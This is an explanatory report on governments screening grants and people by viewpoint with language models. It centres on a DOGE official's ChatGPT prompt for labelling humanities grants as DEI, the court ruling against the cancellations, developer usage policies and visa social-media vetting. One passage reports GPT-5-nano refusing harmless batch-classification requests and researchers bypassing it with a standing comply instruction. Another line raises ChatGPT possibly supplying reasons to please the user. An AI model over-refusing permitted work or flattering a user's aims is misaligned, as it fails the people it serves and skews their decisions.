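# Developer usage policies as a check on government viewpoint screening with language models

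## What is viewpoint screening, and who supplies the language models for it?

Viewpoint screening means sorting speech, grants or people by the opinions they express in order to treat them differently. For most of history, officials had to do this by reading. Since 2025, some have used language models, which are AI systems that read and write text and can sort documents into categories when given plain-language instructions. Most developers, the companies that train these models, publish rules about what customers may do with them. Some of those rules forbid censorship or surveillance, so developers could act as a check on governments that screen.

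An official can screen grants for viewpoint with a spreadsheet and a chatbot. He pastes a short summary of each grant into the chatbot, asks whether the project relates to an idea the administration dislikes, and records the answer in the next column. Justin Fox did much the same in 2025 with grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting office. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), a federal court ruling from New York, quotes the question he put to ChatGPT: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (DEI is diversity, equity and inclusion.) Fox asked for a "Yes" or "No" and a reason, in under 120 characters, and ran the question on 1,162 rows. He never defined DEI, and he admitted that he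 was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars governments from penalising speech for the opinion it expresses, so it restrains the official in that scene but not the private company that makes the chatbot. Kennedy (1995), in *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia*, applied it to a university's student fund because the university was an arm of the state; a private college could have turned down the same student newspaper without breaching it. Officials also cannot shift the blame to the software. When the government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint, McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument".

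A developer's ban on viewpoint screening is a private rule, which the company can interpret, waive for one customer or delete. But a private rule can also go further than the Constitution, since a company may refuse to help with legal activities and may refuse in countries that have no First Amendment. American agencies have already run into such limits. Gizmodo, following a report in Semafor, wrote that surveillance restrictions set by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

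### Sorting text with a written instruction

Keyword search, the crudest way to sort text by computer, long predates ChatGPT. It costs almost nothing, and agencies still rely on it. Zinshteyn (2026) reported in *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions worth of California research grants* that federal agencies admitted using keywords on diversity, gender, vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19 to pick out and end more than a thousand grants at the University of California. Because a keyword search only matches letters, a search for "equity" will catch a study of home-equity loans, and it cannot tell an essay for a policy from an essay against it.

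A trained classifier does better but takes more work. *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to start with a model such as BERT, already trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of books, and tune its final layer on examples that people have labelled for the task. Someone has to write the code, and people have to read and label a new set of examples for each new question.

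Language models remove that stage. A developer trains a model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions. When given a request and a grant summary, the model produces the answer that best fits the two together. The request specifies the category, so an official who wants to search for "gender ideology" instead of DEI changes one phrase. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, or few-shot if the request includes a few worked examples. It takes no programming skill, and the model will also give a reason for each label, which a keyword search cannot do.

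Screening text with a language model is also very cheap. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models written instructions and a few examples per category, then had them sort 3,962 tweets repeatedly under different conditions. The 963,151 classifications cost about $152 in total. Packing many tweets into one request kept the cost down. Without batching, they estimate, a mid-priced model would cost roughly $337 for 400,000 classifications, or less than a tenth of a cent each. At that rate, classifying Fox's 1,162 rows would cost about a dollar, though the total would probably be a few dollars because grant summaries are longer than tweets.

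Two trained research assistants each labelled all of those same tweets, and then a further round settled their disagreements. The need for such labour used to limit screening, because a government that wanted to know which side ten thousand documents took had to pay people to read them, and readers are slow and sometimes give the wrong answer. The humanities agency's staff had already rated each of its recent grants for its connection to DEI. Fox asked ChatGPT his question about the grants that the staff had marked "N/A".

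### Subject, viewpoint and consequence

The tweet experiment also illustrates the differences between sorting by subject, sorting by viewpoint, and viewpoint screening, which people often confuse. One task was to identify tweets about content moderation, meaning the decisions platforms make about what to take down. This sorted tweets by subject, so supporters and critics of content moderation were grouped together. Another task was to identify each tweet's position on Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. This sorted tweets by viewpoint. Neither task was viewpoint screening, because nobody meant to do anything to the people who wrote the tweets.

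Acting on a screening result is a further step that a government can take without a computer. In the case Kennedy decided, a student committee at the University of Virginia read the first issue of a Christian student newspaper, judged that it promoted a religious belief, and refused to pay the $5,862 printing bill.

In practice, the line between subject and viewpoint is blurry. The Supreme Court rejected the university's argument that it had excluded a subject, religion. The paper had lost its funding for discussing racism, stress and eating disorders from a Christian standpoint, while other student papers could discuss those topics with university money. Kennedy still conceded that the distinction "is not a precise one". Fox's question is ambiguous in the same way. Read literally, "relate at all to DEI" describes a subject, since an attack on DEI programmes relates to DEI as much as a defence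 does. McMahon nevertheless treated the question as a filter for a disfavoured viewpoint because of how officials intended to use the answers.

Kennedy saw the first danger to liberty in the state's power to examine publications and classify them by the ideas behind them, even before it distributes any money.

Companies that supply the models can't always tell viewpoint screening from research, because both can use the same prompt (the text a user sends to the model) and differ in how the resulting labels are used. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) includes, among its test tasks for political scientists, sorting statements by their stance towards Trump. A scholar needs those labels to study a campaign, but an agency could send the identical request to decide whose application to turn down.

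### From developer to agency

An agency can get a language model directly from its developer, but often gets it through another company. Cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock rent out access to many developers' models. Integrators build a model into their own products, which they then sell. US intelligence and defence agencies, for example, began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis company.

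Civilian agencies had other ways to get language models, several of them through the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government. PPC Land, a trade news site, lists the channels that closed in early 2026 when the administration broke with Anthropic: the government's AI site USAi.gov, a standing catalogue of approved suppliers, a government-wide contract called OneGov, and the health department's enterprise accounts. The State Department moved its chatbot from Claude to OpenAI. Agencies may still have the same capability after a developer withdraws or the government removes it.

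A model's deployment route is the way it reaches its customer. The five main routes differ in who can see what the customer types.

| Deployment route | Who sees the prompts |
|---|---|
| The developer's own service, such as ChatGPT | The developer |
| A cloud platform | The cloud company, for some models; the developer only if the platform shares them |
| An integrator's product | The integrator, and possibly whoever runs the model for it |
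| A classified network | The government and its cleared contractors |
| Downloaded weights | Only the agency and anyone it hires to run the model |

The terms in the cloud row can change within months. When Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to share data with Anthropic to use it. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, complained that this ruined Bedrock as neutral ground between customers and developers (InfoQ, 2026). According to *Data retention*, the current Amazon Web Services documentation, Amazon now keeps the prompts and answers for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, its staff may review them, and Anthropic receives nothing. Some customers qualify for an exemption from this retention. Amazon need not keep anything for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Two officials could therefore run the same screen on Bedrock with different models, and only one would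 leave a record that anyone outside the agency could look at.

Evidence about classified networks is thin. Anthropic told a federal court that it has no technical means to monitor military uses of its models, alter the models or switch them off remotely, according to Parameter, a news site. The company was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon at the time and had reason to stress how little it could do. But its claim fits the purpose of a classified network, which is to keep outsiders out.

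Anyone can copy and run the files of an open-weight model, with no account and no further contact with the developer. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* reports the finding in its title for political text classification, the kind of task a viewpoint screen requires. Scholars' test sets are not grant files, but an agency that lost its commercial supplier could switch to an open-weight model.

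### Where someone could stop a screen

A usage policy, also called an acceptable-use policy, is a developer's published list of what customers may not do with its models. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. By its terms, it covers anyone who submits inputs to Claude, including people who use it through a cloud provider, a reseller or another company's product. It forbids using Claude to "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization". It allows some other uses only on conditions. For example, before anyone acts on Claude's recommendation about a person's eligibility for public benefits, a qualified human must review it and the person must be told that AI played a part. Anthropic also reserves the right to sign contracts with government customers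 that adjust the restrictions to their mission and legal powers.

A published list of prohibited uses does not block any request by itself. A screen could first fail at the model, which may refuse the request. GPT-5-nano, one of OpenAI's smaller models, sometimes refused harmless requests from Pipal and colleagues to sort large batches of tweets, on the ground that the job fell outside its intended use. The researchers added a standing instruction to comply and continued their work, and an official could do the same.

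The next check is monitoring, which is possible only where someone can see the traffic. Anthropic runs automated detection and may warn, slow down or cut off a customer it suspects of breaking the policy. Anthropic (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but that figure covers violations of every kind and doesn't separate out any that involved a government. On Bedrock, Amazon does the monitoring, which can mean enforcing another company's policy against its own paying customers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for violations of Amazon's own rules or the model developers', after which Amazon may ask the customer for an explanation and suspend access.

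The contract between supplier and agency can incorporate the developer's usage policy or override it. Governments with enough bargaining power prefer an all-lawful-uses clause, which permits any legal use regardless of the policy. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon centered on this demand, as CBS News reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*, although the uses at issue were domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Under such a clause, the developer has no separate say over viewpoint screening, and only the law limits it.

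Courts usually answer that question late. Fox's termination letters went out at the start of April 2025. A preliminary injunction followed within the year, but McMahon did not rule on the full case until May 2026, and the use of ChatGPT came to light only because she ordered the government to produce records it had left out. In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's case over the cancelled University of California grants, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. A lawsuit also needs a plaintiff who knows they have lost something. A scholar whose grant is cancelled gets a letter, but an applicant whom a screen has ranked at the bottom may never find out that anyone asked a chatbot about her.

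## How have officials used language models to screen grants?

In the first three days of April 2025, DOGE officials cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million. The endowment had never cancelled so many at once since Congress founded it in 1965. Justin Fox's question to ChatGPT was one step in the cancellation process.

The case is unusually well documented because two groups of plaintiffs sued and obtained the officials' emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. The fullest account is the 143-page ruling that decided it, McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Some details come from *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), which the American Council of Learned Societies, a federation of 81 scholarly organisations, filed two months before the ruling. The statement gives the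 plaintiffs' side, though nearly every line cites testimony or an exhibit.

Ordinarily, outside experts review an application to the endowment, staff make a recommendation, and then a council of 26 private citizens advises the chair, who decides. Chairs follow the council's advice more than nine times in ten. Cancelling an approved grant was rare. Adam Wolfson, a senior official with about two decades at the endowment, could recall only "a couple" of cases, and in those the grantee had broken the terms of the award.

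### From keyword search to termination letter

Staff did the first round of viewpoint screening without a language model. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. The endowment's chief information officer then told staff to review every grant since the start of the Biden administration and rate its connection to those themes as high, medium, low or not applicable. Staff rated a book about Black and Indigenous farmers in the rural Midwest as high. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, they also rated a grant as high because it "violated the administration's views" on climate change.

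DOGE sent Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two men in their twenties who had never worked in government or awarded a grant. Before they first met the endowment's leaders on 12 March, Fox had already run a keyword search on public descriptions of its grants. His list of "Detection Codes" included "gay", "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "melting pot", but not "white", "heterosexual" or "Caucasian". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and admitted under oath that those labels were subjective. The "Craziest Grants" included a virtual-reality tour of Mesa Verde, the ancient cliff dwellings in Colorado, guided by descendants of the people who lived there.

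Fox then used ChatGPT to review the 1,162 grants that the endowment's staff had cleared. He testified that he wanted to find further grants to put "on the road to termination", so he was using the model to look for reasons against projects that people had already approved. The only information he gave it about each grant was the short description from the endowment's spreadsheet, and neither he nor Cavanaugh opened an application or looked at a project's website.

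The full prompt also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Both phrases appear in answers that McMahon quotes, and one of those answers is nearly 180 characters long, although Fox set a limit of 120. Anyone reading the output would have noticed these small lapses. McMahon doesn't identify the underlying model or the type of account Fox used, and OpenAI regularly replaces the models behind ChatGPT, so nobody could repeat the screen exactly from her description.

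Fox next merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in a single spreadsheet. Each grant got a "Yes" or "No" for DEI and a "DEI Rationale". Where the endowment's staff had seen any risk, even a low one, Fox entered "Yes" and a note that the agency had identified DEI involvement. For the other grants, he copied ChatGPT's sentence word for word.

Grants could be cancelled even if ChatGPT had answered "No". According to the American Council of Learned Societies, Fox and Cavanaugh then reviewed about 400 grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, and treated them as wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. The endowment's leaders could propose keeping a grant only if it was about the American Revolution or if cancelling it would look bad, and never if it had a DEI label. Most of the grants that were kept were archival projects, such as the papers of George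 Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein.

Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, objected. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that the projects his staff had cleared were harmless, and that DOGE should let funding continue where the stated rationale showed no DEI component. He did not know that a chatbot had written the rationales. He also conceded in the email that "it's your decision". Fox had told him the day before that there was "pressure from the top", meaning the White House. Cavanaugh later testified that there had been no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. Cavanaugh and Fox rejected McDonald's advice.

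Fox sent the termination letters himself, from an email account outside the endowment's system, with McDonald's signature typed at the bottom. The letters said that the endowment was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda", but did not mention DEI, ChatGPT or anything about the project concerned. Some recipients had already made plans that depended on the money. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University who was writing a book on consciousness, says that her grant had required her to take leave from teaching. When one group of scholars asked what had happened, the chief information officer told them that DOGE had cancelled their award and that staff like him had not realised it was happening.

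### How many grants, and what "97 per cent" measures

| Stage | Grants |
|---|---|
| On DOGE's first list of "Biden Grants", 12 March 2025 | 1,295 |
| Put to ChatGPT | 1,162 |
| Marked as DEI, by staff rating or by ChatGPT | 1,057 |
| Flagged by neither, then reviewed by Fox and Cavanaugh | about 400 |
| On the final lists to cancel | about 1,477 |
| Spared | about 40 |

Some accounts of the case say that 97 per cent of the grants were flagged as DEI, and others say that 97 per cent were cancelled. McMahon never gives that percentage, but her numbers support only the second claim. If DOGE listed about 1,477 grants and spared about 40, it cancelled about 97 per cent of them. The 1,057 grants labelled DEI were about 70 per cent of the same total.

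ChatGPT did not flag all 1,057 grants either. The 400 or so unflagged grants probably all came from the 1,162 that staff had cleared. If so, ChatGPT answered "Yes" for roughly 760 of those 1,162, or about two in three. The staff ratings account for the remaining 300 or so of the 1,057.

Given these proportions, ChatGPT probably decided the outcome of few grants. No grant marked "Yes" survived, and only about one in ten marked "No" did. Had ChatGPT refused all of Fox's requests, most of the same grants would probably have been cancelled anyway as waste. The model did give Fox a written reason for each cancellation in very little time. The courts still took the label seriously as the government's motive, because the government offered no other reason for cancelling those 1,057 grants.

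The amount of money involved is less certain. Cavanaugh's first list showed about $322 million still unspent, which he suggested the government could claw back. DOGE announced in May 2025 that it had saved $163 million. The court's figure of "over $100 million" is the most conservative.

### What ChatGPT called DEI

Some of ChatGPT's answers are hard to defend under any definition of DEI. When the Historic Albany Foundation wanted to repair the oldest Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York, ChatGPT tied the work to DEI because it would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture. ChatGPT also answered "Yes" to whether a grant to digitise old radio tapes of the Boston Pops, an orchestra known for light classics and marches, related to DEI, because the recordings were "valuable cultural heritage". It gave the same answer for a history of how the plastics industry got American cities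 to rewrite their building codes, with an explanation that mentioned only plastics, waste and city officials and ended in the hashtag "#DEI".

ChatGPT flagged some grants because of a stray word. A whaling museum had used "inclusive" as one of several adjectives for its planned exhibition, and ChatGPT repeated the word in its reason for flagging the grant, a mistake a keyword search would also have made.

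The wording of the question also made a "Yes" more likely. "At all" meant that even a slight connection counted, and a model given no definition can find one in almost any humanities grant, because the humanities are about people and their cultures. McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted grounds for cancelling grants and supplied them to please him. She cites no test of that idea, and the several hundred grants that got a "No" count against the strong version of it.

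According to the American Council of Learned Societies, Fox considered any grant about a particular minority group to be DEI, whether the group was defined by ethnicity, culture, race, religion or gender. He never typed this definition into the prompt, but many of ChatGPT's answers match it. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people in Louisiana during Reconstruction, because the event had affected Black civil rights. Asked under oath why that made it DEI, Fox answered, "It's focused on a singular race." He also agreed that a film about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour was DEI.

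The council goes further and asserts that ChatGPT never labelled a grant DEI because it concerned a white, male or other majority group. The Dutch house in Albany comes close to an exception, but two grants for discussions about war show the general pattern clearly enough. One brought together veterans and residents in West Texas, and ChatGPT answered "No" because the project focused on veterans. The other was about Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT answered "Yes".

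### The ruling of 7 May 2026

McMahon decided the case without a trial, as a judge may when nobody disputes the facts that matter. The government first argued that she had no power to hear it, because the Tucker Act sends contract claims against the United States to a specialised court. She answered that the scholars were relying on the Constitution, not their grant agreements, and were not asking her to award money. This may be the part of the ruling most open to attack, because in two emergency orders in 2025 the Supreme Court had largely accepted the government's argument about other cancelled grants. McMahon said those cases were different because they rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make decisions.

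On the merits, she held that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants. Congress gave the power over the endowment's money to its chair, acting with the council's advice, and Congress had not created DOGE. The government's own lawyers had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was "purely advisory". McDonald testified that he had been the final decision-maker, but he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not, and he had told Fox the opposite in an email. This holding did not depend on viewpoint, AI or any other part of how Fox picked the grants.

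The judge's First Amendment holding does depend on viewpoint. Because a government may choose its own message, she first had to decide whether the grants funded government or private speech. She treated the speech as private because grantees own the copyright in their work and the endowment's terms require a notice that the views are not necessarily its own. She then called the cancellations "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination". Following *Thakur v. Trump*, an appeals court decision, she reasoned that DEI is a viewpoint because it conveys the idea that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable.

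That litigation appears to be the same dispute over University of California research grants that the Supreme Court declined to hear in November 2026. According to CBS News, two agencies had moved to cancel the grants as inconsistent with the president's policies on DEI. The Court's refusal sets no precedent but leaves the lower court's decision in place.

McMahon held that the screen's errors, such as flagging a Boston Pops recording that expresses no opinion about disadvantaged groups, made no difference. The official's motive determines whether there is a violation, so a grantee whom DOGE wrongly took for a supporter of DEI has the same claim as an actual supporter. A more accurate model would therefore not have made the screen lawful, because it would only have found the disfavoured viewpoint more reliably.

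The government also argued that it need not subsidise every kind of speech. The Supreme Court has accepted that principle where Congress itself set the limits on a programme, but Congress had told the endowment to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities, subjects that DOGE treated as disqualifying. McMahon found that targeting grants for their association with the Biden administration was a separate First Amendment violation, a finding that covers the grants DOGE cancelled without a DEI label.

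Her third holding concerned equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination between groups. Fox's keywords and ChatGPT's rationales both sorted projects by race, religion, sex and sexual orientation, and in hundreds of rows the only rationale was that a project concerned a particular group. Courts uphold racial classifications only if they are narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose. The government asked for the most lenient test instead, citing merit and the reduction of waste, but McMahon found that the cancellations failed even that test. Fox testified that he had done nothing to keep ChatGPT from applying the term DEI in a way that discriminated by race.

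McMahon rejected the government's attempt to blame ChatGPT, comparing it to the Flip Wilson character who excused her behaviour by saying "The devil made me do it." She noted that DOGE chose the tool, wrote the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. The government could not name one case in which Fox had read ChatGPT's reason, disagreed with it and spared the grant. She concluded that when officials adopt a model's classifications as part of an official act, those classifications are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

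The judge's reasoning would also apply to an official who carefully checks every answer from the model, since a decision he has reviewed is even more clearly his own, but she did not have to consider that situation. She also did not have to decide what OpenAI might owe the grantees, because the company was not a party to the case.

The judgment declares the cancellations void and permanently bars the government from carrying them out or repeating them on similar grounds. The government must withdraw the letters and notify every affected grantee. McMahon did not order it to pay anyone, and a grantee seeking payment may have to bring a second case in the specialised court. According to Middle Tennessee State University's online entry on the decision, the endowment has begun restoring the grants. Other judges may follow McMahon's decision but do not have to, because it comes from a trial court.

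### Screening at other agencies

Fox and Cavanaugh had assignments beyond the endowment as members of DOGE's "Small Agencies Team", which sent people into a series of small federal bodies to look for spending to cut. Larger departments cancelled grants in bulk too. McMahon cites a case in which the Justice Department ended more than 370 grants, worth over $820 million, that funded work such as preventing violence and human trafficking. In another, a judge found that the Energy Department had no good reason to end grants to recipients in Democratic-leaning states while keeping comparable grants elsewhere. She uses these cases for their legal reasoning and does not describe how the officials compiled their lists of grants to end.

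Officials can do this kind of screening without a language model. They need only an address to screen by state, and agencies used keywords to choose which University of California grants to end. The humanities case suggests why an official might still want a model. Keywords and staff ratings had left more than a thousand grants untouched, and ChatGPT produced objections to most of them.

Outsiders can find it very hard to tell whether an agency has used a language model. Even the endowment's acting chairman did not know, and the letters gave grantees no hint of it. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record, none of which mentioned keywords or AI. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered a fuller search. Some evidence was permanently lost because DOGE staff had used Signal, a messaging app, with messages set to delete themselves. McMahon declined to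 punish the government for the loss because she found no proof that anyone meant to keep the messages from the plaintiffs and no harm to a case they had already won. Few people who lose a grant get such access to an agency's files, so an agency's silence about AI is weak evidence that it used none.

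## How have governments screened people and their posts?

DOGE screened projects, and the scholars behind them lost money. Since early 2025, the US government has also screened foreigners based on the opinions they post online. Those who fail can lose their visas or face arrest and deportation.

### Catch and Revoke

On 6 March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was starting a programme called "Catch and Revoke". Senior officials said they would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, and they meant to cancel the visas of those who showed sympathy with Hamas. To find visa holders who had been arrested at campus protests, officials also planned to check news reports, a federal student database and lawsuits filed by Jewish students, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign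 students*.

Many of the later details come from three unions that sued over the programme: the United Auto Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT). Their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) gives only one side, but they back much of it with government cables, contracts and sworn testimony. They cite an internal State Department cable titled "Catch and Revoke", dated a week before the Axios report. Secretary of State Marco Rubio first used the name in public on 30 April 2025. A month earlier he had refused to tell reporters how officials picked people out, "because obviously we're looking for more people."

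Nobody outside the government can say how many people have lost visas over their opinions. Rubio estimated in late March 2025 that he had signed more than 300 revocation letters, some over opinions and others over crimes. In August 2026 the State Department put the number of visa revocations since Trump's return to office at more than 175,000, but that figure also includes people who committed crimes or broke the terms of their visas.

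The screening soon went well beyond students suspected of supporting Hamas. In June 2025 the State Department told consular officers to examine the whole online presence of every applicant for a student or exchange visa, and applicants had to make their accounts public. Officers were to look for "hostile attitudes" towards American citizens, culture or government, and to consider refusing people whose posts showed "political activism". Citizenship and Immigration Services, the agency that decides on green cards, began to count "anti-American" posts against applicants. According to the unions, the agency's training materials from March 2026 give "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine" as an example of a post that should weigh heavily against someone.

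The recorded scale of this screening is much smaller than the announced scale. In August 2025 the State Department said that all 55 million holders of US visas were subject to "continuous vetting". Citizenship and Immigration Services reported 12,502 social media checks for anti-American views in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 50 each working day, which a modest team could do by hand.

### What is known about the tools

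The best evidence of how officials chose their targets comes from a trial in Boston in July 2025. It describes how Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), set up a "Tiger Team" of analysts and gave it about 5,000 names. Most came from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that profiles people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. The analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5 per cent of the people named and sent the reports to officials who could recommend revoking a visa. One report concluded that Badar Khan Suri, a Georgetown University researcher, "appears to post pro-Palestinian content". The State Department revoked his visa, and immigration agents arrested him outside his home.

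Peter Hatch, the ICE official who oversaw this work, testified that his office normally wrote a report on everyone it reviewed. This time there were so many names that it wrote up only the protesters. A shortage of readers therefore limited the screening. Hatch also received no definition of "supporting terrorist organisations". John Armstrong, the senior State Department official who drafted recommendations for Rubio, had no guidance on what counted as antisemitism and relied on what he called "a common understanding in our culture". Justin Fox likewise did not define DEI in his question to ChatGPT.

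That account of the analysts' work includes no use of AI. The government may still have used it elsewhere, since the trial dealt mainly with the programme's first weeks. NBC News reported in April 2025 that a separate Homeland Security task force was using data tools to search the posts of the country's 1.5 million foreign students.

The unions have also documented the surveillance software that the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security have bought, mostly from federal spending records. These are some of the products:

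| Product | Agencies that have held licences | Advertised abilities |
|---|---|---|
| SocialNet (ShadowDragon) | State Department, ICE | Searches a large store of data from social media, forums and chat rooms |
| ONYX (Fivecast) | ICE, border and airport security agencies | Tracks "shifts in sentiment and emotion" in a person's posts |
| Babel X (Babel Street) | State Department, Homeland Security | Keeps checking for new material about a person after the first search |
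| Tangles (Penlink) | ICE | Analyses the sentiment of posts and adds accounts to a watch list |
| Zignal Labs | ICE | Analyses 8 billion posts a day |

The spending records prove that the agencies paid for these products, and the vendors' marketing shows what the products are supposed to do. Neither proves that an official used one to find people who criticise Israel. The unions make only a loose allegation that the government uses "these or other similar" technologies to look for disfavoured views.

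None of the products the unions list is a general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT or Claude. Software could match keywords, recognise faces and score the sentiment of a text before such models existed, so "AI-assisted review" could mean any of several older techniques. A vendor may have built a developer's model into its product, but the unions do not allege that, and they do not connect the State Department's own chatbot to visa decisions. Apparently nobody has yet shown publicly that Catch and Revoke used a language model, or which developer made it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any developer's usage policy applied.

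### The unions' lawsuit

The three unions sued the State Department and Homeland Security in a New York federal court on 16 October 2025, represented by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, among others. The unions are challenging the searching itself and do not ask the court to undo any one person's punishment. They describe the searching as a joint programme to find disfavoured opinions online, act against the people who hold them and frighten others into silence. They want the court to end the programme and stop the government from using what it has already collected.

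As evidence of harm, the unions cite members who have stopped speaking, deleted accounts, given up union posts or stayed away from rallies. EFF reports that among surveyed members who had changed what they posted, the change they mentioned most often was cutting back on criticism of the Trump administration. One member did not report a wage theft claim for fear of the surveillance. In May 2026 the unions added the new green card guidance to their complaint.

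The unions argue that AI makes the harm worse in two ways. It makes a threat to watch everyone believable, because agents could never read millions of accounts themselves. Software is also bad at judging context, they say, so it flags more lawful speech than human readers would. The second argument is weaker, because people misread posts too. EFF itself recalls an Irish visitor whom border agents turned away in 2012 after he tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", by which he meant partying. The unions' constitutional claim does not depend on the error rate, and neither did the scholars' claim in the humanities case.

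In March 2026 the government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the unions lacked standing because they had not shown a real injury of their own, according to the legal news service Law360. On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the lawsuit proceed (EFF, 2026). At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so Hellerstein has not found that the programme works as the unions describe. But the unions may now be able to demand internal records, which is how the plaintiffs in the humanities case learned about ChatGPT.

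### The rulings on noncitizens' speech

Other courts have ruled on how the government used the results of such searches. Rubio's powers came from two parts of the Immigration and Nationality Act. One lets the State Department revoke a visa, and the other lets the government deport a noncitizen whose presence the Secretary of State reasonably believes would seriously harm foreign policy. Congress barred officials from using the deportation power against lawful opinions unless the Secretary personally finds that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake.

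The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association brought the case that led to the Boston trial, *AAUP v. Rubio*. Judge William Young heard 15 witnesses over nine days. He ruled on 30 September 2025 that Rubio and Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, had deliberately set out to chill pro-Palestinian speech. Officials had routinely called campus protests "pro-Hamas", and they acknowledged that the reports on targeted students did not rely on violence or material support for terrorism. In January 2026 Young set the enforcement policy aside. According to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*, he limited the remedies to members of the groups that had sued. If the government takes action against one of these members, a court will presume retaliation unless the government presents clear evidence of another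 reason.

Stanford University's student newspaper won a broader declaration in *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), which Judge Noël Wise of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided on 28 August. Foreign students on the paper had refused to cover the war in Gaza or asked editors to take down their articles, Higher Ed Dive reports. Both sides accepted Young's findings of fact. Wise held that the government violates the First Amendment when it uses either power against protected speech. She also held that the provisions, when used this way, are so vague that noncitizens have to guess what might get them deported. The vagueness holding bears on automated screening because an official who gives a language model an undefined word such as "antisemitic" leaves its meaning up to the model, and the people being screened have even less chance of knowing what speech could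 count against them.

A third group of plaintiffs study social media platforms. In May 2025 Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners who "censor Americans". He first aimed them at foreign officials, and in July used them against a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court. In December the State Department extended them to skilled-worker visas. According to an internal cable reported by NPR, consular officers were to search applicants' CVs and LinkedIn profiles for work on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation or "trust and safety", and to seek a finding that the applicant was ineligible if any turned up. The same month Rubio barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and Imran Ahmed, a permanent US resident whose organisation documents hate speech online.

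In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy on 14 July 2026 while the case continues. He found that it probably discriminates by viewpoint, because it punishes people who favour more content moderation but not people who oppose it. He wrote that the government "presses its enforcement thumb against one side of the scale", as quoted by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Boasberg accepted that the government may have a legitimate interest in keeping out foreign officials who censor Americans, but the policy also covered researchers and fact-checkers.

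He does not describe any use of AI in the policy, but an officer could paste the cable's instructions and an applicant's CV into a chatbot, and the rule would discriminate in the same way.

In June 2025, Judge J. Michelle Childs dismissed a challenge to the new social media checks on student visa applicants, Inside Higher Ed reported. The plaintiffs objected to the order to unlock their accounts and to the refusal of anyone who showed "hostility" towards the United States. Childs ruled that they lacked standing to bring their First Amendment claim, so she did not decide whether the checks were lawful.

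Of these cases, only the unions' lawsuit is about AI, and no judge has yet ruled on that part of it.

| Case | How officials sorted people | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| *AAUP v. Rubio* | Analysts reviewed names, mostly from Canary Mission | Judgment in January 2026; findings still standing in August 2026 |
| *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* | The same, since the parties accepted Young's findings | Government had not said by 31 August 2026 whether it would appeal |
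| *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* | Officials looked for content-moderation work | Policy suspended in July 2026; no appeal reported |
| Visa applicants' challenge | Officers reviewed applicants' accounts | Dismissed in June 2025; no appeal reported |
| Unions' lawsuit | AI tools, according to the unions | Going forward since October 2026 |

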